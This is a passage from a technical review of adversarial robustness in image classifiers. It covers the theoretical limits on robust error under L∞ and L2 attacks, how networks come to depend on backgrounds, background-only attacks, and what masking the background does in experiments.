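A larger object usually has more pixels that distinguish it from another object. In the model, having more of these pixels always reduces the clean error, but whether it helps under attack depends on the attack's norm.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, however many there are. If the contrast is above 2ε, some of it survives in every pixel, so more differing pixels help the classifier. At a contrast of 0.08, for example, going from 100 differing pixels to 1,000 reduces the lowest robust error from 19% to 0.3%. If the contrast is at or below 2ε, the attacker can remove it from every pixel, and adding more pixels doesn't help.

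An L2 budget has to cover all the changes together. Moving *N* pixels by *c*/2 each takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of (*c*/2)√*N*, so a larger object costs more to erase. The lowest error for an L2 budget ε₂ is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c\sqrt N/2-\varepsilon_2}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{if } c\sqrt N>2\varepsilon_2,$$

and 50% otherwise. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, derived the same expression, on the assumption that the best classifier has a continuous decision boundary. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues gives it without that assumption.

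The next table compares the two attackers at a contrast of 0.06, with σ = 0.1 as before, under the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Differing values *N* | Lowest clean error | Under L∞, 8/255 | Under L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | below 0.001% | 50% | 16% |
| 900 | below 0.001% | 50% | 0.003% |

In a CIFAR-10 image, 900 differing values could come from 300 pixels, a bit less than a third of the picture.

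This bears on the finding of Liang and colleagues that attacks succeed more often on small objects. They used an L∞ budget of 10/255, for which the threshold is 20 steps. If real photographs behaved like the model, size would affect the unavoidable error only for objects that differ from their surroundings by more than 20 steps. Among fainter objects, large ones would be as impossible to classify reliably under attack as small ones, and any measured advantage for large objects would have to come from the particular networks.

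### Objects with both faint and strong parts

Contrast varies across a real object, and a few high-contrast pixels can make a big difference. Suppose two shapes differ in 900 pixels with a contrast of 0.06 and in 4 pixels with a contrast of 0.30. As before, the noise is 0.1 and the L∞ budget is 8/255.

On clean pictures, the best rule weights each pixel by its contrast and practically never makes a mistake. Under attack, the 900 faint pixels point slightly towards the wrong class on average, and the same rule gets 36% of the pictures wrong. A rule that uses only the four strong pixels gets 0.9% wrong under attack, the lowest possible error, and 0.13% wrong on clean pictures. So about 35 points of the first rule's 36% error are defence failure, even though no classifier does better on clean pictures.

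The best linear classifier under an L∞ attack, when noise is equal and independent across pixels, drops every pixel whose contrast is 2ε or less and weights each of the others by its contrast minus 2ε. Dobriban and colleagues derive this rule and call it soft-thresholding. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the dropped pixels help classification when there is no attacker, so training only for clean accuracy favours using them.

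In an extreme example, Dan and colleagues compare two tasks with the same clean error, which is practically zero. The difference between the classes is spread thinly over all the pixels in the first task and concentrated in a single pixel in the second. For both tasks, they set the L∞ budget to half the per-pixel difference in the first task. The lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is 50% on the first task and, for large images, practically zero on the second. Clean error therefore cannot be used to tell which of the two tasks is vulnerable to attack.

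### When images of different classes collide

The threshold *c* ≤ 2ε is a special case of a condition that applies to any pair of images. If a picture of a hare and a picture of a fox are within 2ε of each other, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either one into this midpoint. Whatever label the classifier gives the midpoint will be wrong for one of the two animals. Bhagoji and colleagues call such pairs adversarially indistinguishable.

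Conversely, robust error is unavoidable only if some images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, in whichever norm limits the attacker. If no hare picture is within 2ε of any fox picture, an attacked hare is within ε of the original hare and more than ε from every fox. A classifier can then label every attacked image correctly by checking which class has an image within ε.

For two equally common classes, Bhagoji and colleagues turned this condition into an exact formula:

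$$R_\varepsilon^* = \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi}\;\Pr_{(X,X')\sim\pi}\big[\,\|X-X'\|\le 2\varepsilon\,\big].$$

π pairs images of one class with images of the other, and the maximum is over all such pairings. Suppose there are ten images of hares and ten of foxes, and four hares can each be paired with a different fox within 2ε. The classifier must then get at least one image in each pair wrong under attack, so the lowest possible error is 4 in 20, or 20%. If instead a single fox is within 2ε of all four hares, the classifier can get the four hares right by getting that fox wrong, and the lowest possible error is 5%.

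This limit applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images. If the two-shape model had no camera noise, a classifier could label every clean picture correctly at any contrast above zero, but at a contrast of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255 the attacker would still force it to guess. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) contrasts this kind of limit with a large body of earlier theory that attributed adversarial examples to the mistakes a classifier already makes on clean images.

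Noise makes collisions easy to overlook. Two pictures sampled independently from the model, one of a hare and one of a fox, typically differ by about 0.4 in at least one of the 100 relevant pixels, far more than 2ε = 0.063. But for every hare picture there is an equally likely fox picture with the same noise, and at a contrast of 0.06 the two are within 2ε of each other. A collection of photographs may therefore contain no colliding pairs even if the distribution it came from has many, which makes the condition harder to apply to real image sets.

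### Why resemblance to the background can be harmless

Contrast with the background matters in the two-shape model because only the outline distinguishes the animals. The collision condition itself is not defined in terms of the background. If the hare also had a dark ear tip that differed from the fox by more than 2ε, no hare and fox would collide in the noise-free model, even if the rest of both animals were invisible. A background that reliably differed between the classes would also separate them.

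High contrast with the background does not guarantee safety either. Two species of white seabird on dark water could have the same outline and differ only in wing shade, by 10 steps out of 255. Both birds stand out clearly from the water, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make them indistinguishable from each other.

An object can also match its surroundings in average brightness but differ in texture. One of Frank's examples covers this case for a single pixel, with two classes that have the same mean but different spreads. The best classifier under attack chooses the class with the smaller spread whenever the pixel is within some distance *b* of the mean. Suppose smooth snow has a standard deviation of 0.02, a speckled coat has a standard deviation of 0.2, the two are equally common, and the attack budget is 8/255. Frank's formula gives *b* ≈ 0.076, and the lowest possible error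 using one pixel rises from 10% to 22% under attack.

With more pixels the task becomes easy. Suppose a classifier counts how many of 100 independent pixels in a patch are further than 0.076 from the mean. The attacker can raise the average count for snow to only about 3 and lower it for the coat to only about 59, so a cut-off anywhere near the middle almost never fails. The unavoidable error is therefore close to zero, even though the average contrast between coat and snow is zero. If the speckles were much fainter than the budget, the attacker could flatten them, and this result would no longer hold.

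Camouflage makes successful attacks unavoidable only if it hides everything that distinguishes one class from another. A particular network may struggle under attack to classify an animal that matches its background in brightness but keeps a coarse, high-contrast pattern. The resemblance alone does not prove that a better classifier would also fail.

### Pixels that are only black or white

Shaeiri and colleagues analysed a model with the strongest possible contrast, in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. Each class has a template, and each pixel of an image matches the template of its class with probability somewhat above one half. If the templates differ in 100 pixels and the probability of a match is 0.6, the Bayes error is about 2%.

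An L∞ attacker with a budget below 0.5 can't raise the lowest possible error, because a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel grey, which makes all pictures identical, and the lowest error jumps to 50%. The threshold is again half the difference between the two pixel values, but under Gaussian noise the lowest error climbs steadily as the budget grows towards it, rather than jumping.

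MNIST digits are close to this model because nearly all their pixels are black or white. Shaeiri and colleagues found that adversarial training from random starting weights stopped working on MNIST at budgets above about 0.35. They then took a network already trained at 0.3 and continued its training at 0.4. This network was 90% accurate under attack at 0.4, compared with 15% for an ordinary adversarially trained one, so most of the ordinary network's error at this budget was defence failure.

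At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every digit uniformly grey, so a classifier can only guess among ten digits and should be about 10% accurate. A network trained in the same way appeared to be 80% accurate under attack at this budget because the first attack was too weak to find the perturbations that would fool it. Using more, smaller steps reduced the measured accuracy to 30%, and a further change to the attack reduced it to between 14% and 20%.

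### Distinguishability and its restriction to families of classifiers

An older way to measure how hard a task is under attack leads to limits that apply only to certain classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues defined the robustness ρ of a classifier as the average L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. For a linear classifier *f* with no constant term and two equally common classes, they proved that

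$$\rho(f)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y=-1]\,\big\|_2 \;+\; 2M\,R(f),$$

where *R*(*f*) is the clean error and *M* is the largest norm that an image can have. The distance between the two class averages is what they call the distinguishability of the classes. If it is small, an accurate linear classifier cannot be robust, however it was trained.

For quadratic classifiers, which can also multiply pixel values together, distinguishability is the distance between two matrices, one for each class, that record the average product of every pair of pixels. Two classes can have almost the same average image and still differ greatly in these products, so a task may be hopeless for linear classifiers but easy for quadratic ones.

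Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with tiny pictures of a single bright line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small amount *a* to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier cannot recognise the direction of the line, but it can get every label right by using the picture's total brightness. The robustness of this classifier is *a*√*d* for pictures with *d* pixels. With four pixels and *a* = 0.05, this is 0.1, and no linear classifier that gets every label right can be more robust.

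A quadratic classifier can recognise the direction. Number the pixels 1 and 2 down the left column and 3 and 4 down the right. The classifier computes

$$f(x) = x_1x_2+x_3x_4-x_1x_3-x_2x_4 = (x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3),$$

which is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one. The added brightness cancels because the formula uses only differences between pixels. The robustness of this classifier is 1/√2, or about 0.71, seven times that of the best linear one.

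The collision condition shows the limit on robustness. Every vertical picture is about 1.43 away from every horizontal one in L2 norm. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between two such pictures, so no classifier that gets all the pictures right can have a robustness above half that distance, or about 0.71. The quadratic classifier almost reaches this limit. The linear classifiers have low robustness because they cannot represent the direction of a line, not because the pictures are hard to classify under attack.

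Fawzi and colleagues found the same pattern on real data in several classifiers trained to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST. A linear classifier had a test error of 7.0% and a robustness of 0.08. The most flexible classifier, a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, had an error of 0.5% and a robustness of 0.32. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so a boundary midway between such neighbours would give a robustness of roughly 0.36. The robustness figures may be somewhat too high because the search for the smallest perturbation can miss it.

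The linear classifier in the line example labels every clean picture correctly without using the line's direction. It relies on a difference in brightness, and when the pictures are large, most of that difference is in the background because a line covers only one row or column.

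## How trained classifiers come to depend on the background

Training for clean accuracy doesn't reward a classifier for using the direction of those lines if brightness alone already separates the classes. Photographs also contain clues outside the object. These clues improve accuracy more when the object is fainter, but a classifier that uses them can be attacked through the background as well as the object.

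### A faint object in slightly brighter scenery

In the two-shape model, suppose a hare and a fox differ in 100 pixels at a contrast of 0.06, with noise of 0.1. Suppose also that another 900 pixels, well away from the animal, are lighter in hare pictures than in fox pictures by 0.02, or only about 5 steps out of 255, perhaps because the photographer found the hares in better light.

The best rule for clean pictures weights each pixel by how much it differs between the classes. The share of the average total that comes from the scenery is then

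$$\frac{900\times 0.02^2}{100\times 0.06^2+900\times 0.02^2}=\frac{0.36}{0.72}=50\%.$$

If the animals' contrast were 0.24, the share would be only 6%. The rule depends on the scenery because the animals are faint. As long as nobody attacks, this dependence is useful, since it lowers the clean error from 0.13% to about 0.001%.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can erase and partly reverse the difference in the scenery, and can remove about half the contrast of the animals. The rule that uses both the scenery and the animals is the best rule for clean pictures, but under this attack it gets 58% of the pictures wrong, which is worse than guessing. A rule that ignores the scenery gets 7.6% wrong under the same attack, the lowest error possible. So about 50 percentage points of the first rule's error are defence failure.

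Trained networks may rely on such clues more than the best clean rule would. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network learning whether two inputs differ, when a simpler clue unrelated to the task also predicts the label in the training data. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the simple clue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

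### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much real networks depend on the background. They built ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then made seven altered versions, tracing the object with a program called GrabCut for five and using only a rectangular box around it for the other two.

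The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on each version. Xiao and colleagues trained one on the original photographs and the other on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Random guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

| Object | Background | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | original | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| kept | from another image of the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
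| kept | from an image of a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| kept | from the next class in a fixed order | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| kept | black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| blacked out along its outline | original | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| box around it blacked out | original | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| box covered with copied background | original | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The background gap is the difference between accuracy on same-class backgrounds and accuracy on random ones. Both sets of images contain the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the gap isolates the effect of the background's class. It is 20.2 points for the first network and practically zero for the second. But the second network is 12.7 points less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

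A ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of images from the same nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points, and one trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of images explained much of the smaller gap. More accurate networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they were also less easily misled by the wrong background.

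The first network in the table needed the background for about 35% of the test images, which it classified correctly as whole photographs but misclassified when the same object was on a random background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The five most misleading insect backgrounds made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, but most backgrounds were much less effective.

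The 87.5% is not comparable with an attack success rate at a budget of 8/255, because a new background can change pixel values by hundreds of levels rather than at most 8, and the search picks the background that is worst for the classifier from a large pool. On randomly chosen backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on the larger set was still 75.6% accurate.

ImageNet-9 also probably contains few camouflaged objects. Xiao and colleagues dropped images on which GrabCut failed, and removed very bad outlines from the test set by hand. GrabCut separates regions largely by colour, so it is most likely to fail when an object is the same colour as its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues note that a background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted, but they did not sort the images by contrast, so it is unknown whether the 35% of images that needed the background were the ones with faint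 objects.

### Why adversarial training can increase the dependence

Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce classifiers' use of the background, even though it penalises any clue that an attacker can easily change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it often increased this use. They tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained at five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The background gap was larger than the ordinary network's in nine of the ten L2 cases and five of the ten L∞ cases.

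Robust networks start with lower accuracy, so they have less to lose. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also divided the gap by the accuracy on same-class backgrounds. The gap was 9.7% of that accuracy for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 18.9% for one with L2 training at a budget of 5.

Lower accuracy may explain part of this increase. The L2-trained network is only 56.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. In the data of Xiao and colleagues, a small MobileNet with 67.9% ImageNet accuracy and no adversarial training loses 19.5% by the same measure. The comparison between the two norms is more convincing because, as Moayeri and colleagues note, the L2 and L∞ networks form pairs with similar clean accuracy. Accuracy therefore does not explain why the L2 networks depend on the background more often.

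They also compared two kinds of change to the test images. Noise and blur affect both object and background, and the robust networks' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual places and poses, breaks the usual link between object and background. The robust networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, so the background may not account for the whole loss.

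To explain the difference between the norms, Moayeri and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts a number from several features. Only the "core" features determine the number, but "spurious" ones are correlated with them. For a model with weights θ, they showed that the expected squared error under attack is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2 ,$$

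where σ_θ² is the squared error without an attack. The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights. Against an L2 attacker, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Against an L∞ attacker, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a background feature is an almost perfect copy of an object feature. A model can give the object feature a weight of 1, or give both features a weight of ½. The predictions are nearly the same either way, but splitting the weight lowers the L2 penalty from 1 to 0.71 because the attacker must divide the budget between two features. The L∞ penalty stays at 1 because an L∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget. L2 training therefore favours using the background feature as well, but L∞ training does not.

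This changes if the background feature varies more than the object feature. When its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the object, and the L∞ penalty falls to ⅓. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that models trained with L∞ perturbations relied on the spurious features only when those features were scaled up, while models trained with L1 or L2 perturbations relied on them even without scaling.

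A faint object in front of a distinctive background is an example of the scaled-up case. The white hare differs from the snow by 12 steps, while snow may differ from bare earth by more than 100. If most hares in a training set are on snow and most foxes are on earth, the analysis suggests that L∞ training would make the classifier rely mostly on the ground. Moayeri and colleagues did not test this, and their analysis assumes that object and background features are completely separate. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) follows up on their conclusion that adversarial training can make networks less reliable when such correlations change.

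However, depending on the background can sometimes help a network withstand attack. Moayeri and colleagues added 0.25 to one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. Networks trained with this clue were more accurate on clean test images that kept it, and their advantage was up to four times as large under attack. An attacker would need a budget of about 32/255 to erase a shift of 0.25. Real backgrounds had a similar effect on robust ImageNet networks. Retraining and testing them on same-class backgrounds instead of random ones usually raised their accuracy more under attack than without an attack.

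A classifier should use the background if it differs between classes by much more than 2ε and still does so in the test images. Relying on the background causes avoidable errors when the attacker can erase or reverse the difference within the budget, as in the example with the brighter scenery, or when objects appear against different backgrounds in the test images than in training.

### Generated backgrounds and newer models

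Cut-and-paste images look artificial, and that alone might confuse a network. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the object from a real photograph and used an image generator to replace the background. One model outlines the object, another describes the photograph in words, and the generator fills in everything outside the outline according to a text prompt. To make adversarial backgrounds, Malik and colleagues adjusted the generator's internal inputs over 30 rounds to raise the loss of a ResNet-50, with no limit on how much the background pixels could change.

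The table shows average accuracy on 1,000 images for seven ordinary ImageNet networks and for seven networks each from the CLIP and EVA-CLIP families, which classify an image by matching it to text. The colour and texture results are for the most damaging prompt that Malik and colleagues tried.

| Background | ImageNet networks | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
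| Generated from the photograph's description | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Coloured | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Textured | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

Malik and colleagues designed their adversarial backgrounds to fool a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell to 2.0%. The other six ImageNet networks scored between 14% and 32%. CLIP and EVA-CLIP may have done better partly because they resemble ResNet-50 less, so their scores do not prove that they depend less on backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary new backgrounds. Among them, those trained at larger budgets did better on the adversarial backgrounds.

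Malik and colleagues also left out photographs in which the object had no distinct boundary, such as a mountain tent with a mountain behind it. Their results, like those from ImageNet-9, are therefore mostly about objects that are easy to separate from the background.

More recent experiments often use Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of water or land. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it handles worst. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report 74.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 33.4% when they removed all images with mismatched backgrounds from its training set.

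Retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of images reached 90.7%. The earlier layers must therefore have learned to recognise the birds even though the network relied on the background, so the suppression found in the theoretical model is incomplete here. The same method scored 15.1% when there were no mismatched birds to retrain on.

Roder and Schweighofer instead had a small network locate the birds, then pasted them onto other training backgrounds. With no mismatched birds in the original data, this scored 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for the next-best method. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% under this condition, after training the image encoder on synthetic data to ignore backgrounds. These figures are for clean images, but they suggest that most of the dependence on the background is avoidable.

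Large general-purpose models can also depend on the background. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, SAM 3 had 38.0%, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL had 70.6%, although it was prompted to ignore the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images and found that even the best often relied on misleading correlations. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models may use background shortcuts when evidence of the object is absent or ambiguous, as it would be for a camouflaged animal. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), an image classifier labelled a jay pasted onto a beach as a sea lion.

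A wrong answer on an unusual background does not prove that the background caused it. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP models misclassified 32.1% of an easy image set and 46.6% of a hard one, but the background caused around 6% of the errors in both. Confusion between similar classes can produce the same drop in accuracy. CLIP's low score on Waterbirds may partly reflect uncertainty about which species count as waterbirds, since its overall accuracy was only 60.0%.

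Researchers also disagree about where the dependence comes from. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the training method made a substantial difference even for networks with the same architecture. *Corner Cases* (2025), however, cites earlier work in which the training data mattered more than the method.

### Attacks on the background alone

Swapping a whole background shows that a network uses it, but not that a small perturbation of the background can fool the network. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, using projected gradient descent with the perturbation budget set to zero inside a box around the object. Inception v3, an ImageNet network, classified eight of nine photographs correctly before the attack. Afterwards, the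 correct class was missing from its top ten guesses for all nine. Similar attacks lowered a digit classifier's accuracy from 99.19% to 0.08% and a CIFAR-10 network's from 95.17% to 59.26%.

Rothberg and colleagues then trained small networks on images with perturbed backgrounds, a method they call localized adversarial training. They treated the middle of each image as the object and the rest as background. The table gives the average loss of the CIFAR-10 networks (lower is better).

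| Training | Clean images | Attack on background | Attack on whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.214 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Perturbed backgrounds | 0.211 | 0.23 | 45.37 |
| Perturbed whole images | 0.405 | 0.52 | 2.34 |

Training on perturbed backgrounds protected the network against background attacks without raising its clean loss. It gave almost no protection against an attacker who could also change the object, except on MNIST, where it reduced the loss under a whole-image attack from 68.19 to 0.55, close to the 0.27 reached by standard adversarial training. MNIST digits are simple and stand out strongly, so this result may not carry over to faint objects.

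These networks are small, and a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 result is what one would expect if reducing a network's dependence on the background removes only one way to attack it. *Top-GAP* (2024) also fits this explanation. Its method makes networks focus on a smaller part of the image. On bird photographs, this made background pixels less important but made it easier to change the label by perturbing the bird.

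*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks trained on adversarially perturbed images can learn to classify unperturbed ones, but that on Waterbirds they rely heavily on the background. This is some evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations contain background clues too.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Adversarially trained networks are usually more than 95% accurate under attack on MNIST but only 50–60% on CIFAR-10. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, suspected that MNIST's uniform black background was one reason for the gap. They gave the digits coloured backgrounds, with 2 and 3 sharing a colour, for example, and 5 having a different one. They trained and attacked a network on these images at an L∞ budget of 0.5. Under attack, the network confused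 digits that shared a background colour, but the colours had much less influence on clean images.

A budget of 0.5 is too large for the robust accuracy to be informative. As on ordinary MNIST, an attacker can use it to turn every image uniformly grey, whatever its colours, so a robust accuracy above about 10% would only reflect a weak attack. Elsewhere on MNIST, Tian and colleagues used an attack that takes 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point. If they kept those settings, no pixel could move more than 0.4 from its starting value, so the attack could not reliably reach grey even if every step went in the right direction.

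The pattern of confusions may still be informative, because it shows which wrong labels an imperfect attack reaches first. Tian and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a false association between digits and colours. A simpler explanation is that some wrong labels require smaller changes to the image. An attacker can turn a 2 into a 3 on the same background by changing only the strokes, but turning it into a 5 on a different background requires changing the background as well. A classifier with no false associations could therefore produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with an attack budget too small to erase either the digits or the colour differences would be more informative.

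### Training on images that no classifier can defend

When the distinguishing contrast is below 2ε, the attacker can turn a hare and a fox into the same midpoint. Adversarial training then presents one picture with two labels, a conflict that no choice of features can solve. If the network gives the midpoint a probability *p* of being a hare, the average of the two losses is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln p+\ln(1-p)\big]\;\ge\;\ln 2\approx 0.69 ,$$

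with equality at *p* = ½. The network can do no better than be undecided, however large it is or however long it trains.

In the two-shape model, random noise usually keeps the pictures in a finite training set more than 2ε apart, so this conflict does not appear there. A classifier that memorises each training picture, including its noise, can classify the whole training set correctly under attack and still be at chance on new pictures. High robust accuracy on training images is therefore no evidence that the task is possible.

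Training on such images can also affect other classes. Tian and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least accurate CIFAR-10 classes was 10.8 points on clean images after ordinary training and 52.8 points under attack after adversarial training. Cats were the most vulnerable class, and attacks often made the network classify them as dogs. When Tian and colleagues removed all the dog images and retrained the network, 119 of 200 cat images that it had misclassified as dogs under attack became robust.

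They then kept the dogs but reduced the penalty for unstable answers on them from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. The network had moved the boundary between the classes without getting better at telling them apart. Colliding classes would behave this way, but the experiment does not prove that cats and dogs collide, because a network with poor features would also have to trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other.

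Several methods vary how much robustness they require from image to image. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) argues against a fixed perturbation budget by proving that gradient-based perturbations of equal size raise the loss more on images whose loss is already high. It sets each image's budget according to how vulnerable the image is.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) starts with the same budget for every image, usually for about ten passes through the CIFAR data. It then adjusts each image's budget separately, depending on whether an attack on that image succeeds. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) starts each attack with a small budget and multiplies it by a constant until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum. One of its stated aims is to keep "impossible" adversarial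 examples from harming the network.

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reviews two further variants. Margin maximisation estimates each image's distance from the decision boundary and tries to increase it directly. Customized adversarial training also makes the labels less certain as the budget changes. Uncertain labels discourage overconfident answers, and they are correct for an image midway between a hare and a fox.

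In most of these methods, the budget depends on how the current network responds to an image, not on how much information the image contains. A small budget can therefore mean either that the object is too faint for any classifier or that the network relies on a fragile feature. In the example with the brighter scenery, a network that used the scenery would fail at 4/255, so such a method would reduce the budget for those pictures. This could leave the network dependent on the scenery, although a classifier that ignored it would get 92% of the pictures right at the full budget.

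## What happens when the background is masked

Masking out the background is the most direct way to stop a classifier from relying on it. Papers on masking often combine two operations with different effects. One replaces the background pixels, usually with a plain colour, which changes the image. The other prevents the attacker from altering those pixels, which changes the attacker's budget but not the image.

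### Replacing the background and protecting it

In the two-shape model, at a contrast of 0.06, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can make the hare and the fox identical, so the lowest possible error is 50%. Now suppose that the attacker may change only the animal, and that half of the 100 differing pixels belong to the hare alone and half to the fox alone. In a picture of a hare, the attacker can still darken the hare-only pixels but can no longer lighten the fox-only ones, because they are part of the background. This halves the damage, and the lowest error becomes

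$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(c-\varepsilon)\sqrt N}{2\sigma}\right)\approx 7.6\%,$$

the same as for an attacker who can change the whole picture but has half the budget.

If everything outside the animal is painted black and the attacker may again change the whole picture, the lowest possible error is practically zero, because a light animal on black has a contrast far above 2ε in every differing pixel. But the two animals differ only in outline, and a mask drawn on the unattacked picture gives the classifier that outline in a form the attacker cannot erase. A lower error after masking therefore does not prove that a better classifier could have avoided the error on the original picture.

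Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, wrote the second operation in a general form. With a mask *m* that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the attacker has two budgets:

$$\|\delta\odot m\|\le\varepsilon_F,\qquad \|\delta\odot(1-m)\|\le\varepsilon_B .$$

An ordinary L∞ attack gives the object and the background equal perturbation budgets, ε_F and ε_B. Protecting the background means setting ε_B to zero, and the background-only attacks of Rothberg and colleagues set ε_F to zero. Tong and colleagues gave the background a larger budget than the object, for example 20/255 against 4/255, because people pay less attention to the background. They also added a term to the attack to keep the altered background from attracting attention. These attacks defeated classifiers trained to resist ordinary ones. A real attacker may therefore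 prefer to alter the background, which a test with a protected background does not allow.

### White backgrounds behind cats

Tian and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images of cats by how confidently an adversarially trained network still classified them as cats under attack. The top-ranked images had plain white backgrounds. They then took an image on which the attack had succeeded, traced its background by hand and made it white, and the attack failed. So they did the same to all 1,000 cat images in the test set. The attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with the network's outputs rescaled to make the attack more effective on images the network classified with low confidence.

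The table shows how many of the 1,000 cats the network assigned to each group of labels.

| Images | Cat (correct) | Dog | Other animals | Airplane | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original background | 710 | 88 | 160 | 18 | 24 |
| Clean, white background | 742 | 59 | 129 | 39 | 31 |
| Attacked, original background | 262 | 254 | 387 | 34 | 63 |
| Attacked, white background | 403 | 136 | 306 | 76 | 79 |

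If every image the network classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without one, 262 of 710 correct answers (37%) survived the attack on the original backgrounds, and 403 of 742 (54%) survived on white. The small improvement on clean images explains little of this, because at a 37% survival rate, 742 correct answers would have left 274 under attack, only 12 more than on the original backgrounds. For this network and this attack, the white background made correct answers harder to overturn.

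The reason is much less clear. White fill removes clutter, but it also changes the contrast around the cat, so a dark cat stands out more sharply and a white one loses its outline. The hand-drawn mask may also have revealed the cat's shape in pictures where the attacker could otherwise have blurred it. Because pixel values stop at 255, an attacker can darken a white background but not lighten it, which removes half of the usual range of changes. A mid-grey fill would have left that range intact.

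The white fill also carries information about the class. The number of cats labelled "airplane" roughly doubled, both with and without the attack, perhaps because many airplanes appear against a pale sky. White may also favour "cat" over "dog". Tian and colleagues chose it because the most robust cat images already had white backgrounds, and they changed the backgrounds of cats only. If white makes the network more likely to predict "cat", it would misclassify more dogs on white, and overall robust accuracy might not improve. Repeating the test on all ten classes with several fill colours would show how much of the gain comes from removing the background.

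The network's mistakes were avoidable only if the cats were still distinguishable in the original attacked images. The experiment does not show that they were, because the mask added information that those images may have lacked.

### Networks trained on the object alone
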